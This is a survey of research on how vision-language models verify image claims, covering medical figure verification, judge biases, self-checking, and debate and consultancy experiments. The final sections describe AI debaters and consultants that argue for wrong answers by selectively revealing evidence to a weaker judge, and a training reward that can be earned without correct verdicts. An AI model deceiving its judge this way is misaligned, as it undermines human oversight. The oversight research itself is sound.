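Captions of everyday photographs mostly require a verifier to recognise common objects. Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *M2-Verify*, tested harder claims with a set of more than 469,000 statements about figures in medical and scientific papers. A verifier sees the figure, its caption and a claim, and judges whether the evidence supports the claim. The researchers had language models extract true claims from the papers and then alter some of them to make false ones. For the medical papers, they used seven kinds of alteration. The table shows accuracy on five of them for two open models:

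| Alteration | Example | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or abnormal finding | "no evidence of" becomes "evidence of" | 85.8% | 60.0% |
| Number | a 2 cm tumor becomes 4 cm | 79.0% | 37.7% |
| Diagnosis | cancer becomes infection | 74.8% | 37.4% |
| Location in the body | thalamus becomes basal ganglia | 61.6% | 20.5% |
| Direction of a comparison | "A is larger than B" is reversed | 48.2% | 21.4% |

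InternVL3 scored 76.8% on the medical claims overall but no higher than 60.0% on any kind of alteration, so the results for each alteration seem to cover only false claims. If they do, the model accepted almost 80% of the claims that named the wrong body part. In one case, about an X-ray of a patient with a gastric balloon, it accepted a claim that confused the stomach with the duodenum, the part of the gut just below it.

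Qwen2.5-VL rejected far more false claims, but its overall accuracy was lower, at 71.3%. This can happen when most claims are true, so the model that misses more errors would rank higher on accuracy alone.

A model may judge a claim correctly while making little use of the figure. Without the image, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on medical claims fell only from 71.3% to 71.0%, even though Ansari and colleagues had removed claims that a model could verify from the caption alone. Its accuracy on claims from other sciences fell more, from 70.4% to 53.2%. GPT-4o-mini relied more on the medical images, since its accuracy fell from 77.5% to 56.5% without them.

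Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the reference labels. When two experts judged the same medical claim without seeing its label, they agreed 65.4% of the time. Experts who saw the labels accepted 84.9% of them. The experts' disagreements also suggest that some of these images are hard for anyone to interpret, although a verifier's failure to catch a reversed comparison may be a simple oversight.

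The researchers fine-tuned three models on the dataset, and all three improved. LLaMA-3.2-11B gained up to 28.9 points on claims about mathematics. However, related language models wrote both the training and test claims, so the fine-tuned models may partly have learned how altered claims tend to be worded.

### Explaining and locating an error

To correct a caption, a person needs to know what is wrong with it and where to look. *GAVEL* (Gao, Hashimoto and Saito, 2026) tests how well models explain any mismatch between an image and a sentence about it, and how well they draw a box around the relevant part of the image. The test has 5,606 sentences, mostly with errors that captioning models and image generators made. Professional annotators wrote the reference explanations and drew the reference boxes.

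GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini tied for the highest explanation score, 70 out of 100, but GPT-5 put the box in the right place only 17.4% of the time. A box counted as right if its overlap with the reference box was at least half of the total area the two covered. Two equal squares just pass this test if one is shifted sideways by a third of its width. When the required overlap was lowered to 30%, GPT-5 succeeded 34.1% of the time.

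GPT-5 may have looked at the right part of the image even when it drew the box poorly. Drawing exact boxes is a separate skill, and Qwen3-VL-30B located more errors than GPT-5 (22.8%) despite giving worse explanations (62 out of 100). It is unclear where the box should go when a caption mentions something that isn't in the picture. GPT-5 also graded the explanations, including its own, which may have raised its score.

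The explanation scores also show that the models differ in how readily they find fault. InternVL3.5-8B scored 82 on sentences without an error but between 30 and 54 on the different kinds of error, as one would expect from a model that usually reports no error. GPT-5 scored higher on every kind of error but only 58 on the correct sentences, so if it were used to clean up captions, it might change some that were already right.

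After Gao and colleagues trained a model on about 35,000 annotated sentences, the share of boxes it placed correctly rose from 12.1% to 30.2%, but its explanation score rose only from 54 to 58.

### Judges that prefer the fuller answer

Developers often ask a model to choose the better of two answers instead of judging each claim. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model judging two answers to a question about the name of a park in a photograph. One answer correctly stated that the image didn't show the name. The other gave a name and falsely stated that it was written on a bench. The model chose the second answer, although when asked the question directly, it correctly replied that the name was not visible.

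Zou and colleagues call this preference "informativeness bias". To measure it, they took pairs of answers that people had already compared and had GPT-4o decide, without seeing the image, which answer in each pair was fuller, meaning more detailed and helpful. They then compared how often judges agreed with people when people had preferred the fuller answer and when they had preferred the other one. GPT-4o's results as a judge were:

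| Way of judging | People preferred the fuller answer | People preferred the less full answer | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the two answers | 85.3% | 26.3% | 66.5% |
| Answer the question first, then compare | 80.7% | 31.8% | 65.1% |
| Correct both answers first, then compare | 90.1% | 45.3% | 75.8% |

People preferred the fuller answer in about 68% of the pairs, so a judge that always picked the fuller answer without looking at the image would have been right equally often. That is slightly more often than any of the eight models when they simply compared the answers. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only one point on this benchmark and by about three points on another.

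Fuller answers are usually longer, but length explains only part of the bias. When Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, the difference between GPT-4o's two accuracy figures fell from 59 points to about 45. Another explanation is that people sometimes preferred the less detailed answer because it was clearer, not because the fuller one was false. Zou and colleagues' examples show that a judge can overlook an error it is able to see, but they don't report how often the judges could answer correctly when asked directly, so we can't tell how many of the wrong choices have this cause.

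Having the judge answer the question itself first, which resembles re-solving, did not raise overall accuracy. GPT-4o became better at rejecting false details but also rejected true ones that its own answer had not mentioned. A method called BIRCH worked better. The judge first corrects any statements in the two answers that conflict with the image, then merges the corrected answers into a single reference and compares both original answers with it. Because the reference covers the details in both answers, the judge can check each one. BIRCH roughly doubled the time per comparison in a test with one model.

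Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o chose the wrong answer more than half the time when people preferred the less complete answer. Sometimes it left a false statement in the reference. Other times the reference was correct, but GPT-4o chose the more complete answer anyway.

### Training a verifier by altering and repairing captions

*Perturb, Repair, Verify* (Huang, Du and Snoek, 2026) uses a method called PROVE to train models to spot small errors. The method starts with a correct caption and uses one model in three roles. The model first changes an object, attribute, number or relation in the caption, such as "red car" to "blue car". As the verifier, it then judges the altered caption and explains what seems wrong. It uses that explanation to try to repair the caption, then judges the repaired version.

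The verdicts determine the rewards for the other two roles. Let $y_1$ be the verdict on the altered caption and $y_2$ the verdict on the repaired one, where 1 means acceptance and 0 means rejection. The rewards for altering and repairing are

$$r_{\text{alter}}=a_1y_1+a_2(1-y_2)-a_3C_{\text{alter}},$$

$$r_{\text{repair}}=b_1y_2+b_2\,|y_1-y_2|-b_3C_{\text{repair}}.$$

The term $|y_1-y_2|$ is one if the two verdicts differ and zero if they agree. The $C$ terms penalise larger edits, and each $a$ and $b$ is a fixed weight. An alteration gets a higher reward if the verifier does not detect it or the repair fails. A repair gets a higher reward if the verifier accepts the result and changes its verdict. All three roles share parameters, so training on these rewards also changes the verifier.

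Neither reward depends on whether the verdicts are correct. If the model changes "a large dog" to "a big dog", the caption is still true and the verifier is right to accept it, but the model earns the reward for an unnoticed alteration. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier can reinforce its own mistakes in this way. However, an independent check of the training episodes found that its accuracy had risen by 7.8 points, so its verdicts had not just become more consistent with the model's own repairs.

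Huang and colleagues compared PROVE with other ways of training the same small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on the same 48,000 image-caption pairs. The scores are averages over four groups of tests that require a model to notice small differences between captions:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 83.2 |
| PROVE without repair or the second verdict | 84.2 |
| A fixed set of altered captions | 85.0 |
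| The verifier's own verdicts, without repair | 85.7 |
| Verdicts from a larger model | 86.3 |
| PROVE | 86.9 |

PROVE raised the average by 3.6 points, and the repair step accounts for most of that gain. It beat learning from a larger model by only about half a point, while its own average varied by about 0.3 points between runs. Its main advantage is that it doesn't need the larger model. It also improved two other models, Qwen3.5-4B by 3.6 points and InternVL3-2B by 3.2 points.

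The largest improvement, from 74.6 to 81.8, was on a test of attributes and relations, which are among the things that PROVE alters during training. But scores fell on ViVerBench, a test of visual verification, and on two sets of questions that require reasoning about images, while scores on POPE stayed about the same. PROVE therefore seems to improve the detection of particular kinds of caption error more than verification in general.

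### Image generators that depict claims they recognise as false

In *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026), Ye, Li and colleagues tested whether image generators would illustrate claims that they could recognise as false. They wrote 1,000 false claims on subjects such as elections, health and the economy, and asked four commercial generators to present each one in ten formats, including newspaper pages, social media posts and official notices. In a separate test, they asked the same generators whether the claims were true. Three had to answer with images, which GPT-5.4 then interpreted, while Nano Banana 2 answered in text.

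| Generator | False claims recognised | True claims recognised | Requests that produced a convincing image of the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 100% | 98.2% | 77.0% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 100% | 99.1% | 55.8% |
| Grok Imagen 2.0 | 58.4% | 94.6% | 89.4% |
| Seedream 5.0 Flash | 45.9% | 92.8% | 73.2% |

GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 recognised every false claim, and their results on true claims show that they weren't simply calling everything false. They still depicted most of the false claims convincingly. An image counted as convincing only if GPT-5.4 gave it the highest of five possible scores for how well it presented the claim as true.

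Ye and colleagues call this a "verification-generation gap", but it differs from the gap in which a model can't name a bird but can check a proposed name. A prompt to illustrate a false headline doesn't require the generator to judge whether the headline is true. The generator can identify the headline as false and still follow the instruction, just as a person can draw a unicorn without believing in unicorns. For GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2, the problem is therefore whether the right verdict affects what they draw, more than whether they can reach it.

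A change to the prompt supports this interpretation. When Ye and colleagues told the generators to check a claim before drawing it, GPT-Image-2 refused or failed to produce a fully convincing image in 76.2% of cases, and Nano Banana 2 in 93.0%. The same instruction stopped only 35.7% of attempts with Grok Imagen 2.0, which had missed more than two-fifths of the false claims. Seedream 5.0 Flash had missed even more, yet the instruction stopped 68.4% of its attempts, so its effect doesn't depend only on how many false claims a generator can recognise.

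## Can a model catch its own wrong answers about an image?

When a model checks its own work, every false claim is a mistake it has just made about the same image. A model that checks by solving the problem again, and always repeats its answers, would accept every one of these mistakes. Real models do somewhat better, but in the most detailed study so far they still accepted most of their own mistakes.

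### How often models accept their own mistakes

Jin and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions about medical images. The models had roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, and three were built for medicine. Each model answered the questions and then judged its own answers in new conversations. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, and 48.5% of all their verdicts were wrong.

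The models' balanced accuracy was about 55%, which implies that they accepted about 81% of their correct answers. They therefore accepted most answers, and accepted correct ones only slightly more often than wrong ones. Phi-4-Multimodal accepted the smallest share of wrong answers (46%) and HuatuoGPT-Vision the largest (92%).

A verifier that rejected every answer would have made fewer mistakes. In a sample of 6,000 of these answers, 41.2% were correct, so it would have been wrong about 41% of the time. Keeping only the answers that the actual verifier accepted would raise the share of correct ones from 41% to about 45%.

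Re-solving doesn't fully explain this leniency. A model that checked answers by solving the question again would reject at least one of two competing answers. Jin and colleagues took 255 cases where Phi-4 had accepted one answer and asked it about a competing answer to the same question. It accepted both answers in 187 cases (73%). In 68 of the 255 cases, one answer was "yes" and the other "no", and Phi-4 accepted both in 63 of them.

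### Are a model's own errors harder for it to reject?

To separate general leniency from a particular weakness for one's own errors, Jin and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the verdicts from their test in which all six models judged one another's wrong answers as well as their own. For an answer from generator $i$ and a verdict from verifier $j$, it can be written as

$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})}=v_j+g_i+d+s_j\,[i=j]+u.$$

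Here $v_j$ is the verifier's general leniency, $g_i$ is how easily verifiers accept the generator's errors, $d$ is the effect of the dataset, and $u$ accounts for differences between individual questions and answers. The bracket is one when the generator and verifier are the same model and zero otherwise, so $s_j$ measures any extra tendency of a model to accept its own errors. The odds ratio $e^{s_j}$ is the factor that multiplies the odds of acceptance when the error is the model's own.

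All six odds ratios were well above one. If a verifier accepts a certain kind of wrong answer from other models 60% of the time, the lowest ratio, 2.32, means it would accept the same kind of wrong answer from itself 78% of the time. With the highest ratio, 8.53, it would do so 93% of the time.

The last two columns of the table come from the test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. They show how many percentage points more often each model accepted its own answers than other models' answers:

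| Verifier | Odds ratio for own errors | Preference for own wrong answers | Preference for own correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |

Every model favored its own answers, whether they were right or wrong. On average, the preference was 7.1 points stronger for wrong answers, but only 3.3 points stronger without Gemma. No model's odds ratio for this difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing six models. There is therefore strong evidence that models favor their own wrong answers, but weak evidence that they favor them more than their own correct ones.

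Jin and colleagues don't identify the cause, though they mention shared blind spots and answer style as possibilities. A model that checks an answer by solving the question again would also show both preferences, even if it couldn't recognise its own writing.

### Why a second look rarely helps

Jin and colleagues argue that, unlike with an equation, there may be no easier way to check an answer to a visual question than to solve the question again. To check "the mass is in the left kidney", a verifier has to find the mass and identify the kidney, just as the generator did, but it has also been given a plausible answer.

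The argument doesn't apply to every visual claim. A claim that gives an exact location can save the verifier from searching the rest of the image. But checking "there is no fracture" requires the same search as answering the original question, and the name of a disease or a bird doesn't indicate which part of the image to examine.

The problem might be easier to fix if the verifier is not using the image, or if the proposed answer is influencing it. To test whether the verifier uses the image, the researchers replaced each image with the most similar other image from the same dataset, usually one used for the same type of question. The models still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers and 70.4% of the correct answers they had originally accepted. The pooled rates in the appendix are higher, at 74.3% and 79.6%, but the difference is similarly small.

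About a third of the acceptances changed when a similar scan replaced the image, so the models did use the image, but not in a way that separated right answers from wrong ones. The test is limited because the similar scan may show the same organ or disease, in which case the model should still accept a correct answer.

To test the second explanation, the researchers had the models answer again without seeing their first answer. In 79.0% of cases where the first answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it. In a stricter count of 1,503 such cases, only 125 of the new answers (8.3%) were correct. Comparing the two answers was a worse check than asking the models directly for a verdict. It accepted about 90% of wrong answers and had a balanced accuracy of 53%. If the models had always repeated their first answer, it would have accepted 100% of wrong answers and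 had a balanced accuracy of 50%.

Showing the verifier where to look didn't reliably help either. In 194 cases, the researchers marked the relevant region of a scan or cropped the image to it. Marking the region lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7.6 points and of correct answers by 6.4 points. Cropping lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 13.7 points and of correct answers by 23.8 points, but the sample is too small to be sure that cropping harms correct answers more.

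A last test gave the verifiers the evidence in words. The researchers took 40 scans in which annotators had drawn a box around a structure, and made claims about whether the box's center lay in the left or right half of the scan, or the upper or lower half. The verifiers' explicit verdicts were correct 54.8% of the time with no coordinate, 52.9% with a true but irrelevant coordinate, and 60.4% with the coordinate that settled the question.

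Jin and colleagues conclude that evidence helps when it bears directly on the disputed point. But even when the verifier had the right coordinate and only had to compare it with the midpoint, it got four verdicts in ten wrong, which poor vision can't explain.

Some tasks allow a check that differs from a second attempt. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) uses ARC puzzles, in which a solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of colored grids. A model works out its answer from a text version of the grids, then checks a picture of that answer against the pattern. This check consistently improved results, while checking in text alone often failed or made them worse. The method suits grids because text can describe them completely, which is not true of a photograph.

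### How MirageCheck tests an answer

Jin and colleagues designed MirageCheck to turn an answer into something narrower that the model can observe. They tested it only on medical images, but a hypothetical bird photograph can illustrate the steps. Suppose a model mistakes a black-footed albatross for a Laysan albatross and accepts its own answer.

The model first names the bird again in a new conversation that doesn't include its earlier answer, and this time it outputs "black-footed albatross". In the next step, called contrast, it receives both names without the photograph and writes a neutral question that would distinguish them, such as "What color are the bird's head and belly?"

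In the next step, measure, the model receives the photograph and the question in another new conversation, but not the two names. It replies that the head and belly are dark. In the last step, bind, it receives this written observation and the two names in random order, without being told which was its original answer. It chooses the name that better fits the observation, here "black-footed albatross", so MirageCheck withdraws the earlier acceptance.

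MirageCheck uses the second name only to determine what to look for. If the model had detected a white head and belly, the method would have kept "Laysan albatross" even though the second attempt gave a different name. The method also relies on what the model has learned from text, since the model writes the question without access to the image. It would fail if the model hadn't learned how the species differ or couldn't identify the color.

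The table gives averages over the five medical datasets. The share of correct answers rejected follows from the other two figures:

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a verdict | 72.9% | 16.0% | 55.5% |
| Answer again and compare | 89.6% | 5.2% | 52.6% |
| Gather visual findings first, then judge | 58.9% | 25.5% | 57.8% |
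| MirageCheck | 39.5% | 38.0% | 61.2% |

MirageCheck almost halved the rate at which models accepted wrong answers, but it more than doubled the rate at which they rejected correct ones. On PMC-VQA, for which the researchers report both rates directly, the share of correct answers rejected rose from 14.8% to 31.4%. If 41% of all answers were correct, about 52% of those that passed MirageCheck would be correct, so a user still couldn't rely on an answer just because it passed.

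The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper's breakdowns by model and by dataset don't match. MirageCheck accepted 44.8% of wrong answers in the breakdown by model and 39.5% in the breakdown by dataset. Its advantage over the next best method in the table is 14.6 or 19.4 points, depending on the breakdown.

Greater strictness can't explain MirageCheck's improvement in balanced accuracy. On PMC-VQA, Jin and colleagues found that MirageCheck raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 64.2%, while rejecting answers at random lowered it to 55.3%. They describe the number of rejections as matched, but their published rates show far fewer under random rejection. The conclusion still holds, because rejecting accepted answers at random always moves a balanced accuracy above 50% closer to 50%, however many are rejected.

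The published steps for MirageCheck describe only what happens when the model's second attempt differs from its first, so it is unclear how the method finds a competing answer when the two match. On PMC-VQA, rejecting an answer whenever the second attempt disagreed lowered false acceptance from 72.5% to 64.9%. MirageCheck lowered it to 40.3%, so it must have challenged many answers that the model had repeated.

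MirageCheck needs about nine requests to the model for each answer. On two datasets, the researchers compared it with a majority vote over nine ordinary verdicts. Among the cases where every method gave a verdict, MirageCheck accepted 56% of wrong answers and the vote accepted 76%, so the extra requests alone don't account for the gain. False acceptance rose by about three points when the model could see the competing names during the measure step.

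### What happens when a model acts on its own verdicts

Many systems send a verifier's verdict back to the generator so it can revise its answer. Jin and colleagues ran this loop for five rounds, with the same model in both roles. After each round, the generator received its previous answer, the verdict and the verifier's explanation.

The loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, while 67% to 96% ended up wrong and accepted. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, so the models also changed some correct answers to wrong ones. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it includes an instruction to give "a corrected answer" whatever the verdict was.

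With MirageCheck as the verifier, average accuracy after five rounds was 41.3%, almost the same as at the start. Better checking prevented the loss of accuracy, but it didn't help the models find the right answers. The results varied widely. On VQA-RAD, Qwen3-VL ended at 34.0% with ordinary verdicts and 59.5% with MirageCheck. In seven of the 30 combinations, accuracy was lower with MirageCheck.

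Over the five rounds, 87.7% of the initially wrong cases received at least one false acceptance with ordinary verdicts, compared with 42.7% with MirageCheck. The share was higher with MirageCheck in three combinations, all involving MedGemma.

This measure can't fall from one round to the next, so its growth doesn't show that feedback made the verifier more lenient. If each check had independently had a 71% chance of accepting a wrong answer, 99.8% of cases would have been falsely accepted at least once within five rounds. The actual share was lower, which suggests that later checks often repeated the earlier verdict. Asking the same model five times therefore provides much less protection than asking five independent reviewers.

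### Choosing among several answers

A model can also use its judgment to choose among several attempts at the same question. In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu and colleagues compared this method, best-of-N, with a majority vote, which needs no verifier. They tested one ordinary model and five trained by reinforcement learning, all with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy on 754 geometry questions from the GeoQA dataset, with four attempts per question for the methods that sample:

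| Model | One answer, no sampling | Own choice, with image | Own choice, without image | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B (ordinary) | 13.8% | 16.3% | 15.6% | 16.0% |
| R1-VL-2B | 26.9% | 28.9% | 28.2% | 30.2% |
| R1-VL-7B | 39.7% | 44.6% | 43.9% | 44.2% |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 44.2% | 27.5% | 31.6% | 46.4% |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 48.3% | 44.3% | 46.2% | 52.1% |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 60.1% | 59.9% | 59.8% | 61.9% |

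Majority vote scored higher than the model's own choice for four of the six models, and less than half a point lower for the other two. It scored higher in every comparison with eight attempts, and on MathVista, a broader set of visual mathematics questions.

Wu and colleagues also report that models verify better without the image, but in the table this holds only for the two VLAA-Thinker models. Across all 21 comparisons in the paper, leaving out the image helped in ten, hurt in ten and made no difference in one. Many of the differences are smaller than one percentage point, which is fewer than eight questions on GeoQA. The results suggest that some models gained little from the image when verifying, but VLAA-Thinker-7B's score on MathVista fell by 4 to 7 points without it.

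VLAA-Thinker-3B did far worse when it chose among its answers than when it gave only one. Wu and colleagues explain that the VLAA-Thinker models tended to solve the question again when asked to pick a response. Their low scores therefore partly reflect a failure to follow instructions, and may be a poor measure of how well they could tell the answers apart.

The paper tested no text-only models, so its conclusion that they don't have this problem rests on earlier studies. A majority vote is also a hard baseline to beat. R1-VL-7B's accuracy rose by almost five points when it chose among its own answers, so its judgment may have been useful even though a vote worked about as well with four attempts.

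These results don't measure how often the models would accept a wrong answer. A model that chooses among four answers has to pick one even if all are wrong. It can also pick the answer that three of the four agree on, which amounts to a majority vote. It could choose the best answer even if it would accept all four when asked about each separately. A model that rejects most wrong answers could still choose badly between two that it accepts.

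Reinforcement learning can lead models to interrupt their reasoning with remarks such as "Wait, I made a mistake". Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify answers that contained this kind of backtracking or checking, and found no consistent link between it and accuracy. In 3% to 20% of the cases where a model's final choice was wrong, depending on the model, another of its attempts included backtracking or checking and was correct.

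### Ordinary images and larger models

Medical images may be an unusually hard test. Jin and colleagues compared five models on two medical and two general image sets, again using the models' own mistakes. The models accepted their mistakes 22 to 34 percentage points less often on the general images. If the medical rates in this sample were close to the 71% average, the models still accepted between a third and a half of their mistakes about general images. The medical and general questions also differed in ways other than subject, and the researchers offer the comparison only as a reason for studying medicine.

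On more general questions, the benefit of self-checking depends on the prompt. In *When to Rethink*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL-3B check each of its answers and retry the ones it rejected. On questions about ordinary images, final accuracy was between 47.2% and 52.4% with five versions of the checking prompt, and the best prompt for one dataset was not the best for another. Having the model write its own checking questions didn't help. Accuracy fell from 51.7% with one question to 50.2% with three, and it also fell on science questions and tables.

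Zhu and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty behind the first answer carries over to the checking questions. This fits the results from having a model answer again without seeing the candidate answer. They also found that larger outside judges generally helped more, in a series from 2 to 38 billion parameters.

Larger commercial models are better at some related tasks. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tested models on scientific figures with altered captions. Phi-4-Multimodal, one of the six models in the medical study, repeated the altered content in 95% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 each scored 0.89 for resisting it. But when asked about parts of a figure that the researchers had blurred, GPT-5.2 made up an answer 96% of the time, so a model that resists false captions isn't necessarily cautious in general.

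Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, provide a more direct test of recent commercial models. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke invented details. It got 96 wrong. Fourteen models then judged its answers, including GPT-5.4 mini itself. The results for five of them, with balanced accuracy calculated from the two rates, were:

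| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, judging its own answers | 17.7% | 7.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 22.6% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6% | 6.1% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 9.5% | 76% |

GPT-5.4 mini caught fewer of these mistakes than any other judge. Leniency alone doesn't seem to explain this, because Gemini 3 Flash rejected about as few correct answers but more than twice as many wrong ones. We would expect this pattern if models have trouble detecting their own errors. But all the answers came from one model, so we can't separate that effect from GPT-5.4 mini's general weakness as a judge.

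The judges caught deliberate wrong answers much more often than natural mistakes. Cai and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini write deliberate wrong answers to 70 easy questions, and the 14 judges rejected 84% of these on average, but only 42% of the model's natural mistakes. A verifier that does well on deliberate errors may therefore still miss most natural ones, although the two sets of questions also differed in difficulty.

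Self-checking often includes the reasoning behind an answer, which can make a model less likely to reject wrong answers. When the judges also saw a short justification, the share of wrong answers they rejected fell from 42.4% to 29.7% on average. They also rejected fewer correct answers, so they became more inclined to accept answers in general, with no clear change in their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, rejected slightly more wrong answers when it saw the justification.

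Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025) found in *mmJEE-Eval* that even a strong solver can miss its own mistakes. GPT-5 correctly answered 83.9% of questions from an Indian university entrance exam, which it received as images. When shown its own wrong solutions, it reported an error in only 21.9% of them. Llama 4 Scout answered 40.4% of the questions correctly but reported an error in 72.6% of its wrong solutions. Since the test used only wrong solutions, a model that always reports an error would get a perfect score. GPT-5's mistakes may also have been harder to detect than Llama 4 Scout's. Only about 30% of the questions required interpreting a diagram.

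The rates from small open models can't be applied directly to larger ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejects wrong answers far more selectively than any of the six models in the medical study, but it was judging another model's mistakes. The commercial judges also had their reasoning set to the lowest level. Cai and colleagues excluded every question that GPT-5.4 got wrong with extended reasoning, yet with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 accepted 65% of the wrong answers to the remaining questions. It might catch many more if it reasoned as long about a proposed answer as it did about the question.

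## Can a weak judge check image claims with help from stronger models?

A judge that can't check a claim alone may be able to if another model points it to the right part of the image. For example, InternVL3 judged only 62% of claims about bird species correctly, but it might do better if a stronger model pointed out the feature that distinguishes the two candidates. However, the stronger model may be wrong, or may try to persuade the judge regardless of whether its answer is true.

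### Debate and consultancy

In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and a judge decides whether to believe it. In debate, two models argue against each other before the judge decides. Suppose a photograph shows a Laysan albatross and a consultant claims the bird is a black-footed albatross. The consultant can show the judge the bird's dark wings, which fit both species, and leave out its white head. In a debate, the opposing model would show the judge the head.

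*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two debaters each state an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

Irving and colleagues support this claim with an analogy to complexity theory. A judge with limited time can check one proposed answer and its proof, which covers the problems in NP. With an opponent, an answer $x$ to a question $q$ has to survive every possible objection $y$:

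$$\exists x\,\forall y:\ H(q,x,y)=1.$$

Here $H$ is the judge's verdict, which is 1 if the judge sides with the first debater. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory but unlimited time.

For example, in a debate about how many primes there are below a huge number, the first debater states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is also wrong, and the opponent points to it. They keep halving the range until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. A dispute about a photograph may also narrow to one detail, such as the color of a bird's head, but the judge then has to see that detail correctly.

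### The first pixel experiment

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few pixels chosen at random from those that form the digit. With six pixels, it named 59.4% of the digits correctly.

Two agents saw the whole digit. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing pixels to reveal to the judge. They could not lie about the pixels. The agents were search programs that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move, so they needed no training.

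| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can change its answer | Debate, liar commits to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate helped most when the liar had to commit to one wrong digit at the start. The judge then only had to compare two digits instead of choosing among ten, but this didn't make success by guessing more likely. Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted a success only if the honest agent won all nine, so a judge that flipped a coin would succeed on average once in 512 images.

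The honest agent's advantage was that it could choose different pixels to refute each lie. It could reveal pixels that rule out a 3 in one game and pixels that rule out a 7 in the next, while the unaided judge had to use the same few pixels to tell all ten digits apart.

Most of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suggest this happened because the rules did not let the honest agent reveal the blank space where an 8 would have a stroke.

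The experiment had no consultant, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from having an opponent and how much from having any agent choose the pixels. Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, with each debater allowed to reveal one pixel. They found it extremely difficult to lie successfully, but they played the game only informally.

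### Selection accuracy and judge accuracy

A follow-up experiment in 2026 added a consultant, which the earlier experiment lacked. The researchers divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge four of them. They used MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs), each with ten classes. They also made a version of each dataset in which simple differences, such as average brightness, no longer helped to tell the classes apart.

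The judge was again a small image network. Given four random cells, it correctly classified 60.59% of MNIST images and 39.30% of CIFAR-10 images. A network of the same design given whole images scored 99.24% and 70.88%.

The researchers measured two kinds of accuracy:

- Selection accuracy is the share of images for which the consultant or first debater proposes the true class.
- Judge accuracy is the share of images for which the judge gives the true class its highest probability after seeing the evidence.

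Selection accuracy matters most to someone who will use the stronger agent's answers and needs the judge only to keep that agent honest, while judge accuracy matters most to someone who will rely on the judge's verdict. These judges chose among all ten classes, so neither measure shows how accurately a verifier would accept or reject a single claim.

The agents in this experiment proposed whichever class they predicted the judge would favor, whether or not it was correct, so selection accuracy measures how well the judge's preferences led them to the correct class.

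Four cells of the image could in principle be enough for the judge. When a helper chose the cells that made the judge most confident in the full-image network's answer, the judge's accuracy rose to 99.24% on MNIST and 70.15% on CIFAR-10. But a helper that can choose cells this well can also choose cells that support a wrong answer.

### Stronger agents and an untrained judge

The researchers first used a judge trained only on random cells and varied how well the agents chose their evidence. The strongest agents always made the best move for their side. Weaker ones picked at random from a shortlist of good moves, a method called quantilization, and the weakest revealed cells at random. Even the weakest agents could make good proposals, because they chose the class that the judge favored on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells.

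The table gives selection accuracy:

| Dataset | Weakest agents | Strongest consultant | Strongest debaters, four turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| FashionMNIST, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

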